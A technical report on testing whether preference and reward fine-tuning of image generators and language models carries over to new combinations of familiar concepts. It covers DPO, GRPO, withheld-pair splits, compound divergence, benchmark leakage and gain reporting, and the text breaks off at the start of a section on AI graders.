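# Testing whether preference fine-tuning generalizes to new combinations of familiar concepts

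## What preference tuning changes and what counts as a new combination

Preference tuning further trains a pretrained AI model to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments scores highly. Developers apply it to chatbots, image generators and video generators, usually late in training. Nobody can collect judgments on every request a user might type, so the method's usefulness depends on how well its effects carry over to requests that the tuning didn't cover.

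A demanding test of whether preference tuning generalizes is a request that combines familiar concepts in a new way. Suppose an image generator's tuning included green umbrellas, bagels on tables, metal trumpets, flamingos, and many objects to the left of others. Then someone types "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", an example of the odd requests in the *GenEval 2* test set for image generators (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The tuned model may well draw it correctly, but it is harder to establish whether the tuning is responsible.

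### From raw model to tuned model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This teaches it a great deal about the world but very little about what a user wants. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch, because the training goal is to capture the statistics of text while the user's goal is to get something done. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, executive orders, online gambling rules and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that went through the later training stages, stops after a two-sentence answer.

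Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. People write or select good answers, and the network trains to imitate them, still one token at a time. This requires someone to produce the good answers, and judging answers is often easier. Most people can pick the funnier of two jokes, though few could explain what makes a joke funny. Preference tuning learns from such comparisons between whole responses, training the network to move toward the preferred response and away from the other.

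A text-to-image model instead starts from pure random noise. A network takes in the prompt and the current noisy picture, then predicts the direction in which to change the picture so that it looks a little more like an image that fits the prompt. Repeating this step many times produces the finished image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40 steps by default. During pretraining, the network learns these directions from real images blended with noise.

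### One round of tuning

A round of preference tuning begins with many prompts, such as "a green umbrella to the left of a monkey". For each prompt, the model generates two pictures and a person picks the better one. The developer then has a table of prompts $x$, preferred outputs $y_w$ and rejected outputs $y_l$.

The classic pipeline turns the table into a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use:

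$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two pictures with equal scores each win half the time. A picture that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only score differences within a prompt matter, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and these data provide no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

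Then the generator itself changes. It produces fresh outputs for the tuning prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Left alone, this would also push the generator toward anything the reward model happens to overrate. So the objective carries a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

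$D$ is the set of tuning prompts, $\pi$ is the model under tuning and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model. In this report, "base model" means the model immediately before the tuning step, not the raw pretrained network, because we want to measure what that step changes. A chatbot has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning by then. The KL divergence is the log probability of an output under the tuned model minus its log probability under the base model, averaged over the tuned model's own outputs. A large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model close to the base model. Rafailov and colleagues want this because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from, and because without the penalty the tuned model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

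This objective has an exact solution, and it is worth a look:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one, so the ideal tuned model is the base model reweighted according to the reward. Suppose the base model draws the umbrella and the monkey correctly in 10% of its pictures, and the reward is 1 for a correct picture and 0 for an incorrect one. The ideal tuned model draws them correctly 45% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 86% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. If the base model never draws them correctly, no value of $\beta$ helps. The objective averages over the prompts in $D$ and has no term for the bagel and the flamingo. The formula therefore doesn't determine how parameter changes made for the umbrella and the monkey will affect pictures of the bagel and the flamingo.

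Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to get rid of the separate reward model. Solving it for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels once Bradley-Terry takes a difference. What remains is a loss on the generator itself, direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

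Lowering this loss makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the base model's. The developer collects the comparisons once, and the rest of the process resembles ordinary supervised training.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard algorithm before it trained a second large network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO instead generates a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and grades each against the others:

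$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the model generates four pictures of the umbrella and the monkey and only one is right, that one gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. The update makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the rest less probable, with a cap on the size of each change and a KL penalty. If all four fail equally, every numerator is zero and the prompt doesn't push the model toward higher reward. With GRPO, the model therefore learns from prompts where some of its attempts already score higher than others. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question.

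The usual sampler for these image models is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so Liu and colleagues added randomness at every step. This makes the attempts vary and gives each step a probability that the update can raise or lower. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during tuning to save compute. The approach caught on quickly, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers in the line of work that followed.

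### Atoms, and three ways for a prompt to be new

Kamath and colleagues measure a prompt's complexity by its atomicity, the number of atoms it contains. An atom is a single object, attribute, relation or number, so the words "a" and "and" are not counted. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and adding that the pigs jump over a sheep brings the total to five. The bagel prompt also has five: green, bagel, to the left of, metal and flamingo.

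For a language model, the atoms can be operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses operations on small data structures such as lists. A task with one operation might be to insert 4 into [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A longer task might then delete the item at position 0, leaving [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. Each step works on the result of the step before, so an early mistake makes the final answer wrong. In a picture, a mistake in one object doesn't have to affect the others, so a bagel can be the wrong color while the flamingo next to it is still correct.

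With atoms in hand, "new" can mean three quite different things.

A new combination is an arrangement of atoms that never occurred in tuning, although each atom did. The bagel prompt qualifies if tuning used each of its five atoms, but only in other combinations. Arrangement matters because "a brown dog with a black cat" and "a black dog with a brown cat" contain the same atoms. Philosophers call the ability to handle such combinations systematicity. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, test for it by training a model on two words that never appear together, then giving it inputs that contain both. For lists, tuning could cover runs of insertions and runs of deletions of the same length, and the test could alternate insertions and deletions. Some combinations are newer than others. Only the full sentence is new if tuning included both green bagels and metal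 flamingos, but if no bagel was ever green, the model also faces a new pair, which is presumably harder.

A new atom in a familiar pattern is a different case. For example, a prompt might replace the flamingo with a walrus, which no tuning prompt mentioned, or ask for the list in reverse after tuning only on insertions and deletions. Success with the walrus would suggest that whatever the tuning taught about "to the left of" is not tied to particular objects. The walrus is absent only from the tuning data, since a base model that had never encountered one in pretraining could hardly draw it.

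Finally, a prompt can contain more atoms than any tuning prompt did. "Three green bagels to the left of two metal flamingos in front of a pink pig" has ten. If the tuning prompts had at most five, the difficulty is keeping track of all ten, even if each atom and each pair is familiar. Hupkes et al. call the corresponding ability productivity and test it with sequences longer than those in training. Similarly, He et al. tune on problems of length 5 to 10 and test on lengths up to 30.

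Experiments often conflate these. Tuning a model on single insertions and single deletions, then testing it on long interleaved sequences, changes both the combination and the number of atoms, so either could cause a failure. He et al. partly separate the two by comparing chains that repeat one operation with chains that switch between two.

A new combination differs from an ordinary change of topic or style. A prompt that asks for the green umbrella and the monkey in watercolor, or puts the list task in a chatty email, may be off-distribution, meaning systematically unlike the tuning prompts, while the atoms keep their old arrangement. (Watercolor could be called an atom, but the attributes that Kamath and colleagues count are colors, materials and patterns.) Transfer to such prompts is little evidence of recombination. After reinforcement learning on questions from two English mathematics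 collections, the model in *DeepSeekMath* improved on every other benchmark in the evaluation, including the Chinese ones. That is real generalization, but it doesn't show whether a tuned model can chain two skills that it practiced only separately.

### The gain over the base model

A tuned model that draws the bagel and the flamingo correctly can combine the parts, but the base model may have been able to as well. The test should therefore measure the gain, which is the tuned model's score minus the base model's score on the same prompts with the same grader. The grader is the person or program that decides whether an output satisfies its prompt.

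In the Flow-GRPO experiments of Liu and colleagues, similar scores after tuning can reflect very different gains, even on prompts of the same kind as the tuning prompts. On requests for a single object, the score rose from 0.98 to 1.00, a gain of 0.02. On requests about relative position, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99, a gain of 0.75. Gains have to shrink near the ceiling because there is less room to improve. The share of remaining error removed corrects for this by dividing the gain by the distance from the base score to a perfect one. It is about 99% for position and 100% for single objects, though the second figure deserves little trust because it rests on a gap of 0.02 between rounded numbers.

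The sampling settings have to match as well. An image generator's guidance setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) report that the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.63 at one guidance value and 0.23 at another on the same test. Comparing models at different settings could therefore create or erase a gain of 0.40 without any tuning. Two of the four tuning methods Wang and Ying compare use the lower guidance value, so they measure each tuned model against the base model at the tuned model's setting.

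The question is whether the tuned model beats the base model on new combinations by about as much as on familiar ones. The gain may carry over fully, shrink, disappear or become negative, and the tuned model's raw score could look decent in all of these cases.

Tuning can produce a gain without creating a new ability. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which this kind of training mostly draws out what the base model can already do. The reweighting formula fits that view, as does the fact that GRPO needs the model to succeed occasionally. On this view, a gain on new combinations would mean that the model had become more reliable at combining concepts, which it could already do. Lambert expects the view to hold for lighter tuning recipes but doubts that it covers the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models.

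### Human preferences and fixed rules

GRPO can use scores that don't come from people. Reward tuning is further training toward outputs that score highly, whatever the source of the score, and preference tuning is one case of it. Another case uses a rule-based reward, which is a score computed by a fixed check. Liu and colleagues ran an object detector over each picture. If the prompt specifies four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For colors and positions, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for the right color or position. The list tasks are even simpler to score because each has exactly one correct answer. For human preferences, Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images made from the same prompt.

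These signals reward different things. The detector-based rule scores whether the right things are in the right places and ignores how good the image looks. When Liu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, accuracy under the rule stayed at 0.95, but an automatic measure of image quality fell to 2.77, compared with 4.07 for the base model and 4.01 with the penalty. PickScore combines fit to the prompt and visual appeal into one number, so a model could raise it with nicer lighting and leave the flamingo on the wrong side of the bagel. A preference gain on new combinations may thus have nothing to do with combining. A rule also applies in the same way to every combination of things that its detector can recognize, whereas a reward model has to generalize from its own training comparisons and can misjudge what they did not cover.

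The line between rewards based on human preferences and rewards based on rules is a little blurry. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, but trained it on data from checking whether answers were correct, so the model approximates a rule and does not reflect human preferences.

Wang and Ying found that gains from rule-based rewards and from learned preferences can behave differently. They generated N images per prompt, with N up to 128, and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). For models tuned on a rule for composition, the gain on harder prompts shrank as N grew and eventually became negative. For models tuned on PickScore, it held roughly steady. This makes it unsafe to assume that a finding about rule-based rewards holds for human preferences, and much of the clearest evidence on new combinations comes from rules. The result does not establish that learned preferences generalize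 better, because the task, prompts and grader changed along with the reward, and models tuned on a different rule, for rendering text, kept a positive though shrinking gain.

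## How test prompts are built and kept separate from training

"A green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo" is a new combination only if the tuning prompts don't contain it, so researchers must choose what to withhold before tuning starts. Many of their designs come from work on small language networks between 2017 and 2020, when researchers did not yet know whether a network trained from scratch could recombine words at all.

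### From random splits to withheld combinations

The easiest split is random. For example, a researcher could generate 10,000 different prompts from the template "a COLOR OBJECT to the left of a COLOR OBJECT", using 10 colors and 20 objects, and set aside a random 1,000 for testing. No test prompt would appear in tuning, but there are only 200 color-object pairs and each of the 9,000 tuning prompts contains two, so the model would be tuned on each pair about 90 times. A high test score would rule out mere memorization of whole prompts, but it would show almost nothing about how the model handles pairs it wasn't tuned on.

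Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, showed how misleading a random split can be. Their SCAN dataset has 20,910 commands such as "jump twice", each paired with the correct sequence of actions (JUMP JUMP). They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy.

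Then they withheld combinations by including "jump" in training only as a one-word command, alongside the full range of commands for other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". When tested on commands such as "jump twice", the best network was right 1.2% of the time, compared with 90.3% in the same experiment with "turn left". This is probably because the left-turn action also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while the jumping action occurred only in the answer to "jump". Removing a phrase from the inputs had not removed the concept from the training data. An image researcher could make the same mistake by deleting every prompt with the word "bagel" but keeping other training images that show bagels.

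Accuracy also depends on how many other combinations each atom appeared in during training. When training included 8 longer commands with "jump", accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Similarly, a bagel in a new color is a harder case if tuning showed bagels in only one color than if it showed them in nine colors out of ten. So a test of withheld pairs should state how many other combinations each atom appeared in.

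Training can also withhold a familiar concept from a particular role. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) trained networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), while the test uses it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). COGS has 21 gaps of this kind between training and test, with 1,000 test sentences each. The networks scored 96–99% on ordinary held-out sentences and 16–35% on the gaps. For pictures, the equivalent would be to put bagels on the left in every tuning prompt and on the right in the test.

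A low score on such a split still needs careful interpretation. *ReCOGS* (2023) later traced much of the difficulty of COGS to three incidental details of its formula notation, so some of the apparent failures to combine meanings were failures to produce that notation.

A different design withholds atoms, the individual concepts, from training. For *Separate-and-Enhance*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2023) took 220 concepts, half of them animals and half objects, and tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 of them. Each test prompt paired two concepts, and a picture succeeded if an object detector found both. The tuning adjusted attention, which links words to regions of the picture, so that two objects no longer competed for the same region and neither faded out. It did not use preferences or rewards.

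| Test pairs | Number of pairs | Base model | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts in tuning (seen-seen) | 100 | 0.212 | 0.299 | 0.087 |
| One concept in tuning (seen-unseen) | 80 | 0.227 | 0.305 | 0.078 |
| Neither concept in tuning (unseen-unseen) | 20 | 0.203 | 0.294 | 0.091 |

The gain is about the same in every row, which suggests that tuning taught the model something about drawing any two things at once. The last row has only 20 pairs, though, and the layout doesn't isolate new combinations. The seen-seen pairs are drawn at random from the 200 tuning concepts, so the seen-seen row would have to be split into pairs that appeared together in tuning and pairs that didn't.

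Prompts with more atoms than those in training have to be longer, and the added length can itself cause failures. Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right. When they forced it to produce the right number of actions, it reached 60.2%, so much of the failure came from stopping too early. Kamath and colleagues point out that several image generators use a text encoder that cuts off everything after 77 tokens, so part of the prompt may be lost when someone expands a short prompt into a paragraph. A clean test of atomicity would build its long prompts only from pairs and relations that tuning covered, so that only the length is new.

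Finally, a researcher can test on a benchmark that somebody else wrote. This is closest to what users care about, because their requests don't follow the tuning template either. If scores improve, that is good evidence that the model learned more than one sentence pattern. It is hard to tell why scores didn't improve, however, because the vocabulary, wording, number of atoms and grader may all have changed at once.

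### Measuring how new the combinations are

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) measure how much training and test differ in their atoms and in their compounds, which are combinations of atoms. They want atoms to be equally common in both sets and compounds to differ as much as possible. If training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test could include "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

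Both numbers use the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two frequency distributions overlap. If item $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the training set and $q_k$ of the test set, then

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a training set $V$ and a test set $W$, with atom frequencies $\mathcal{F}_A$ and compound frequencies $\mathcal{F}_C$, atom divergence and compound divergence are

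$$\mathcal{D}_A(V\|W) = 1 - C_{0.5}\big(\mathcal{F}_A(V)\,\|\,\mathcal{F}_A(W)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{D}_C(V\|W) = 1 - C_{0.1}\big(\mathcal{F}_C(V)\,\|\,\mathcal{F}_C(W)\big)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5 for atoms, which weights training and test equally, because atom frequencies should match across the two sets. For compounds it is 0.1, so the result depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less on how often.

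A small grid makes this concrete. Suppose the prompts name one object in one color, and the researcher withholds the diagonal:

| | bagel | umbrella | trumpet | flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **green** | test | tuning | tuning | tuning |
| **red** | tuning | test | tuning | tuning |
| **blue** | tuning | tuning | test | tuning |
| **yellow** | tuning | tuning | tuning | test |

The 12 tuning prompts contain 24 atoms, and each of the eight colors and objects occurs three times. The four test prompts contain eight atoms, each occurring once. Every atom therefore makes up one eighth of both sets, and

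$$\mathcal{D}_A = 1 - 8\sqrt{\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18} = 0$$

No pair occurs on both sides, so with color-object pairs as the only compounds, $\mathcal{D}_C = 1$. This is the ideal case.

If the researcher withholds the whole green row instead, compound divergence is still 1, but atom divergence rises to 0.5 because green makes up half of the test atoms and none of the tuning atoms. If the tuned model then does badly, the cause may be difficulty with green itself rather than with combining concepts.

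The small exponent makes compound divergence sensitive to slight contamination of the split. If the diagonal pairs appear in 1% of the tuning prompts, spread evenly, compound divergence falls from 1 to $1 - 0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.37$. With an exponent of 0.5, it would fall only to 0.90, and the split would look nearly clean.

Some pairs are harder than others before tuning starts, and the two numbers don't account for this. Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, note that captions rarely mention the color of broccoli. Image models learn to treat it as always green, and often draw it green even when the prompt specifies yellow. The same is probably true of flamingos and pink. If the withheld diagonal happens to contain the easy pairs, the tuned model will look better at new combinations than it is. Rotating the diagonal fixes this.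 A 4-by-4 grid has four diagonals that don't overlap, if they wrap around the edge. Tuning four copies of the model, each with a different diagonal withheld, lets every pair serve once as a new combination and three times as a familiar one.

Real datasets aren't neat grids, so Keysers and colleagues built their splits with a greedy algorithm. It starts with empty training and test sets and repeatedly adds the example that keeps atom and compound divergence closest to their targets. They applied it to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a program generated from rules, each paired with its database query. They kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and raised compound divergence to about 0.7. Their compounds range from pairs of rules to much larger structures, and they weighted them to avoid double-counting a part that mostly occurs inside one larger structure.

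All three networks scored above 95% on a random split and below 20% on the high-divergence splits, even with about 96,000 training questions. Across many splits, accuracy correlated strongly with compound divergence ($R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.88) but only weakly with the difference in length between training and test examples (0.11 to 0.22). Length still had some effect, since accuracy on a split by output length was lower than its compound divergence would predict.

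Because rules generated the CFQ questions, the atoms of each question are known exactly. For data that people wrote, *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) requires only that each atom occur at least once in training. Its algorithm then swaps examples between the training and test sets to raise compound divergence. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the method to video, with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes as atoms, an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6. An image researcher could do the same with colors, objects and relations, but would first have to decide which combinations count as compounds.

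### The prompt sets

Most image results in this field come from a few public prompt sets. One of the most popular, introduced in *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), has 553 prompts in six tasks. The last column here uses the counting rule of Kamath and colleagues and ignores the words "a photo of".

| Task | Template | Prompts | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a OBJECT | 80 | 1 |
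| Two objects | a photo of a OBJECT and a OBJECT | 99 | 2 |
| Counting | a photo of NUMBER OBJECTs | 80 | 2 |
| Colors | a photo of a COLOR OBJECT | 94 | 2 |
| Position | a photo of a OBJECT POSITION a OBJECT | 100 | 3 |
| Attribute binding | a photo of a COLOR OBJECT and a COLOR OBJECT | 100 | 4 |

The objects are the 80 classes of COCO, a widely used collection of labeled photographs. The prompts use 11 basic colors, the numbers 2 to 4, and the positions above, below, left and right. The overall score is the average of the six task scores, so drawing a single object counts as much as giving two objects the right colors. No prompt has more than four atoms, which limits how much can be learned about the effect of adding more.

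*T2I-CompBench*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues, has 1,000 prompts in each of six categories: color, shape, texture, spatial relations, other relations such as "hold" or "look at", and complex scenes. In each category, 700 prompts are for fine-tuning and 300 are for testing. The prompts for left, right, top and bottom include mirrored versions, in which the two nouns trade places. If one prompt puts a girl to the left of a horse, another puts the horse to the left of the girl, so a model can't succeed by always drawing the girl on the same side.

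In the color, shape and texture categories, 200 of the 300 test prompts use adjective-noun pairs that occur in the training prompts, and 100 use pairs that don't. Those 100 prompts provide a ready-made test of withheld pairs, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the "unseen" pairs may contain words that are also missing from the training prompts, since the whole set has 2,316 different nouns and the rule only guarantees that the pair is new. Second, the labels only hold for a model tuned on the 700 training prompts. A researcher who tunes on something else and reports a single score for all 300 test prompts can't separate performance on familiar pairs from performance on new ones.

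*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds prompts without fixed templates. It starts with one random object and adds $k$ random concepts, with $k$ from 1 to 7, from eight categories that include sizes, textures and artistic styles. The language model GPT-4o then works out which concept belongs to which object, writes a natural sentence and checks it for contradictions, so a glass horse is allowed but a triangle-shaped person isn't. The categories leave out actions because most objects can't cut, dance or fly. Since the generator can produce millions of prompts, a model can't memorize the test. However, the method gives up some control over the prompts. GPT-4o sometimes has to add an object, for example to show that another one is tiny, so a picture may need more things in it than $k$ suggests.

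Kamath and colleagues went back to templates for GenEval 2, but with more slots. The vocabulary has 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers from 2 to 7. For two objects the pattern is a number or "a", an attribute, an object, a relation or "and", and then a number, attribute and object again. Everything except the objects is optional. The bagel prompt can be built up like this:

- "a bagel and a flamingo" has 2 atoms.
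- "a bagel to the left of a flamingo" has 3, because the relation replaces "and".
- "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo" has 5.
- "three green bagels to the left of two metal flamingos" has 7, which is the most that two objects allow.

The set has 800 prompts, 100 at each atomicity from 3 to 10. Prompts with more than 7 atoms need a third object, so the hardest prompts also contain the most objects. A drop between 7 and 8 atoms could come from the extra object as easily as from the extra atom. Prompts with equal atomicity can also test different skills. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms, like the bagel prompt, but it requires counting and a verb, while the bagel prompt requires two attributes and a position.

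GenEval 2 is an obvious test for a model tuned on GenEval-style prompts, but it introduces many new concepts at once. Half of its 40 objects aren't in COCO, and its materials, patterns, verbs, "in front of", "behind" and the numbers 5 to 7 are also new. For such a model, the bagel prompt tests more than recombination, because GenEval has no materials and COCO has neither bagels nor flamingos. A researcher could come closer to testing recombination alone by scoring only the GenEval 2 prompts in which every atom also occurs in the tuning prompts.

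T2V-CompBench is similar to T2I-CompBench, but tests video generators. Its seven categories include attributes, spatial relations and counting, as well as some that only make sense over time, such as an object changing color or two characters each performing their own action.

### Leakage

A split only works if the test material stays out of the training data. In this report, leakage means either that test prompts appear in the training data or that training prompts were built from the same templates as the test prompts.

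Xie and colleagues found that BLIP3o-60k, a popular set of training pictures from GPT-4o's image generator, contains about 7,000 picture-prompt pairs whose prompts nearly duplicate the GenEval templates. They applied supervised fine-tuning to Harmon-1.5B, which had scored 72.9 on GenEval. Training on the full set raised the score to 84.95, while training without the 7,000 pairs raised it only to 80.88. On DPG-Bench, which uses long and dense descriptions, the two versions scored 85.19 and 85.24. The template pairs therefore accounted for about a third of the gain on GenEval and none of the gain on DPG-Bench.

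This doesn't prove that the model memorized anything, because the 7,000 pairs also gave it concentrated practice in exactly what GenEval measures, such as placing two objects and coloring them correctly. Removing them may have removed a real skill. But a skill that shows up under one set of templates and not on DPG-Bench is narrow. When Xie and colleagues tuned the model with their own method, which has it reconstruct pictures and uses no captions, removing the pairs lowered its GenEval score by only 0.45 points. The experiment concerns supervised fine-tuning, and reward tuning on template prompts might be more or less sensitive.

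The usual way to keep test prompts out of training is to delete training prompts that also occur in the test, but this does very little about shared templates. GenEval's attribute-binding template, with 80 objects and 11 colors, can produce 695,200 different prompts. The test uses 100 of them, so deleting those leaves 695,100 prompts with the same structure. For example, removing "a photo of a red bench and a blue cup" leaves "a photo of a red bench and a green cup". The result is a valid random split with the usual limits, since a model tuned on the remaining prompts can still train on the same sentence frame and the same kind of picture, with two plainly visible objects side by side.

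Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, went further for GenEval 2. They tuned an image generator on critiques of its own pictures, using 50,000 prompts that they had filtered against the 800 official ones. The filter compares scenes as well as text, so it treats "a bagel to the left of a flamingo" and "a flamingo to the right of a bagel" as the same scene and drops both from the tuning prompts if either is in the test. Parts of a test scene can still get through, so the tuning prompts might include a green bagel to the left of a wooden flamingo. For GenEval, their tuning prompts follow the test's format but don't exactly match any of its prompts.

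Pretraining also affects results, but it is harder to control because researchers usually can't search all the data a large model was trained on. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced words in a language test with words that were not in the models' pretraining data. Accuracy dropped drastically for the pretrained models but not for networks without pretraining, so part of the pretrained models' apparent skill at combining words had come from already having learned those words.

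But leakage can't explain everything that pretraining does. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on computer code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Both tests are in English, so the pretraining data could hardly have contained the answers. Some combinations are also rare enough to be new even to a pretrained model. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, severely lacks combinations beyond $k = 3$.

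In practice, "unseen" nearly always means unseen in fine-tuning. That's acceptable for measuring a gain, because the base model had the same pretraining and its score already reflects whatever it learned there. But a gain on these prompts isn't enough to show that the ability is new.

### Comparing gains and reporting them

Even with a clean split, raw gains can mislead. Suppose tuning raises a model's score from 0.80 to 0.90 on familiar pairs and from 0.40 to 0.55 on withheld ones. The gain is 0.10 on the familiar pairs and 0.15 on the withheld pairs, so the model seems to improve more on what it never practiced. But it had only 0.20 left to gain on the familiar pairs and 0.60 on the others. Section 1's share of remaining error removed takes this into account:

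$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}}}{1 - s_{\text{base}}}$$

The share is 50% for the familiar pairs and 25% for the withheld ones, so by this measure the tuning worked half as well on new combinations. For the three groups of pairs in *Separate-and-Enhance*, the shares are 11%, 10% and 11%, so the conclusion from the raw gains still holds for that paper.

The correction matters even more when atomicity varies. Suppose a prompt counts as correct only if every atom is correct, atoms succeed independently, and tuning only raises the success rate per atom from 0.95 to 0.97. The score then rises from 0.86 to 0.91 on 3-atom prompts and from 0.60 to 0.74 on 10-atom prompts. The raw gain is more than twice as large on the long prompts, which could be mistaken for a special improvement on complicated scenes, even though the improvement per atom is the same. The share of remaining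 error removed is 39% for the short prompts and 35% for the long ones, which reflects that equal improvement much better. This measure assumes that a perfect score is attainable, which is false if the grader rejects some correct pictures.

Either measure needs a base model run under the same conditions as the tuned one. The guidance settings must match, as in Section 1's example, and so must the use of prompt rewriting, where a language model expands the request before the image generator receives it. In the human ratings that Kamath and colleagues collected on GenEval, rewriting alone raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 77.0% to 92.8%, so comparing a tuned model with rewriting to a base model without it would be meaningless. Tuning another copy with the withheld pairs included also helps, because it shows how much there was to gain on them. The rotating diagonal provides such copies without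 extra tuning runs.

Scores can vary with both the random seed used to generate a picture and the seed used for the tuning run. Generating each picture several times from different noise, as Xie and colleagues did with 12 seeds for some of their scores, averages out only the first kind of variation. Kim and Linzen trained networks that differed only in their random seed, and accuracy on new combinations varied with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, while ordinary test accuracy hardly changed. Wu, Xing and colleagues repeated one tuning experiment with three seeds. The GenEval 2 score rose in every run, from 13.3 to 40.4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. A gain that large would have been convincing with one seed, but a gain of 3 points would not.

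Results should also be broken down by atomicity, because an average over 3 to 10 atoms can hide the fact that a gain disappears at 6. This leaves a smaller sample at each atomicity. With 100 prompts per atomicity, one picture each and a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, compared with 1.8 points for all 800 prompts. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the noise in the difference between their scores, but a change of a few points between neighboring atomicities usually means nothing.

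Finally, a report should state how the researchers chose the settings and the version of the model to test. Keysers and colleagues recommend tuning the settings on a random split, because choosing them by their score on withheld combinations leaks information about the test. Picking the best of 20 saved checkpoints by its GenEval 2 score leaks information in the same way. Wu, Xing and colleagues built a separate development set of 800 prompts so that they could keep the official 800 for evaluation.

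## How outputs are judged and where the judges fail

Even a perfectly clean split is useless if the grader can't tell a correct picture from an incorrect one. Having three people rate one picture for each of GenEval's 553 prompts takes 1,659 judgments for one version of one model. Reward tuning also needs a score for every picture the model generates during tuning. Most researchers therefore use other AI models as graders.

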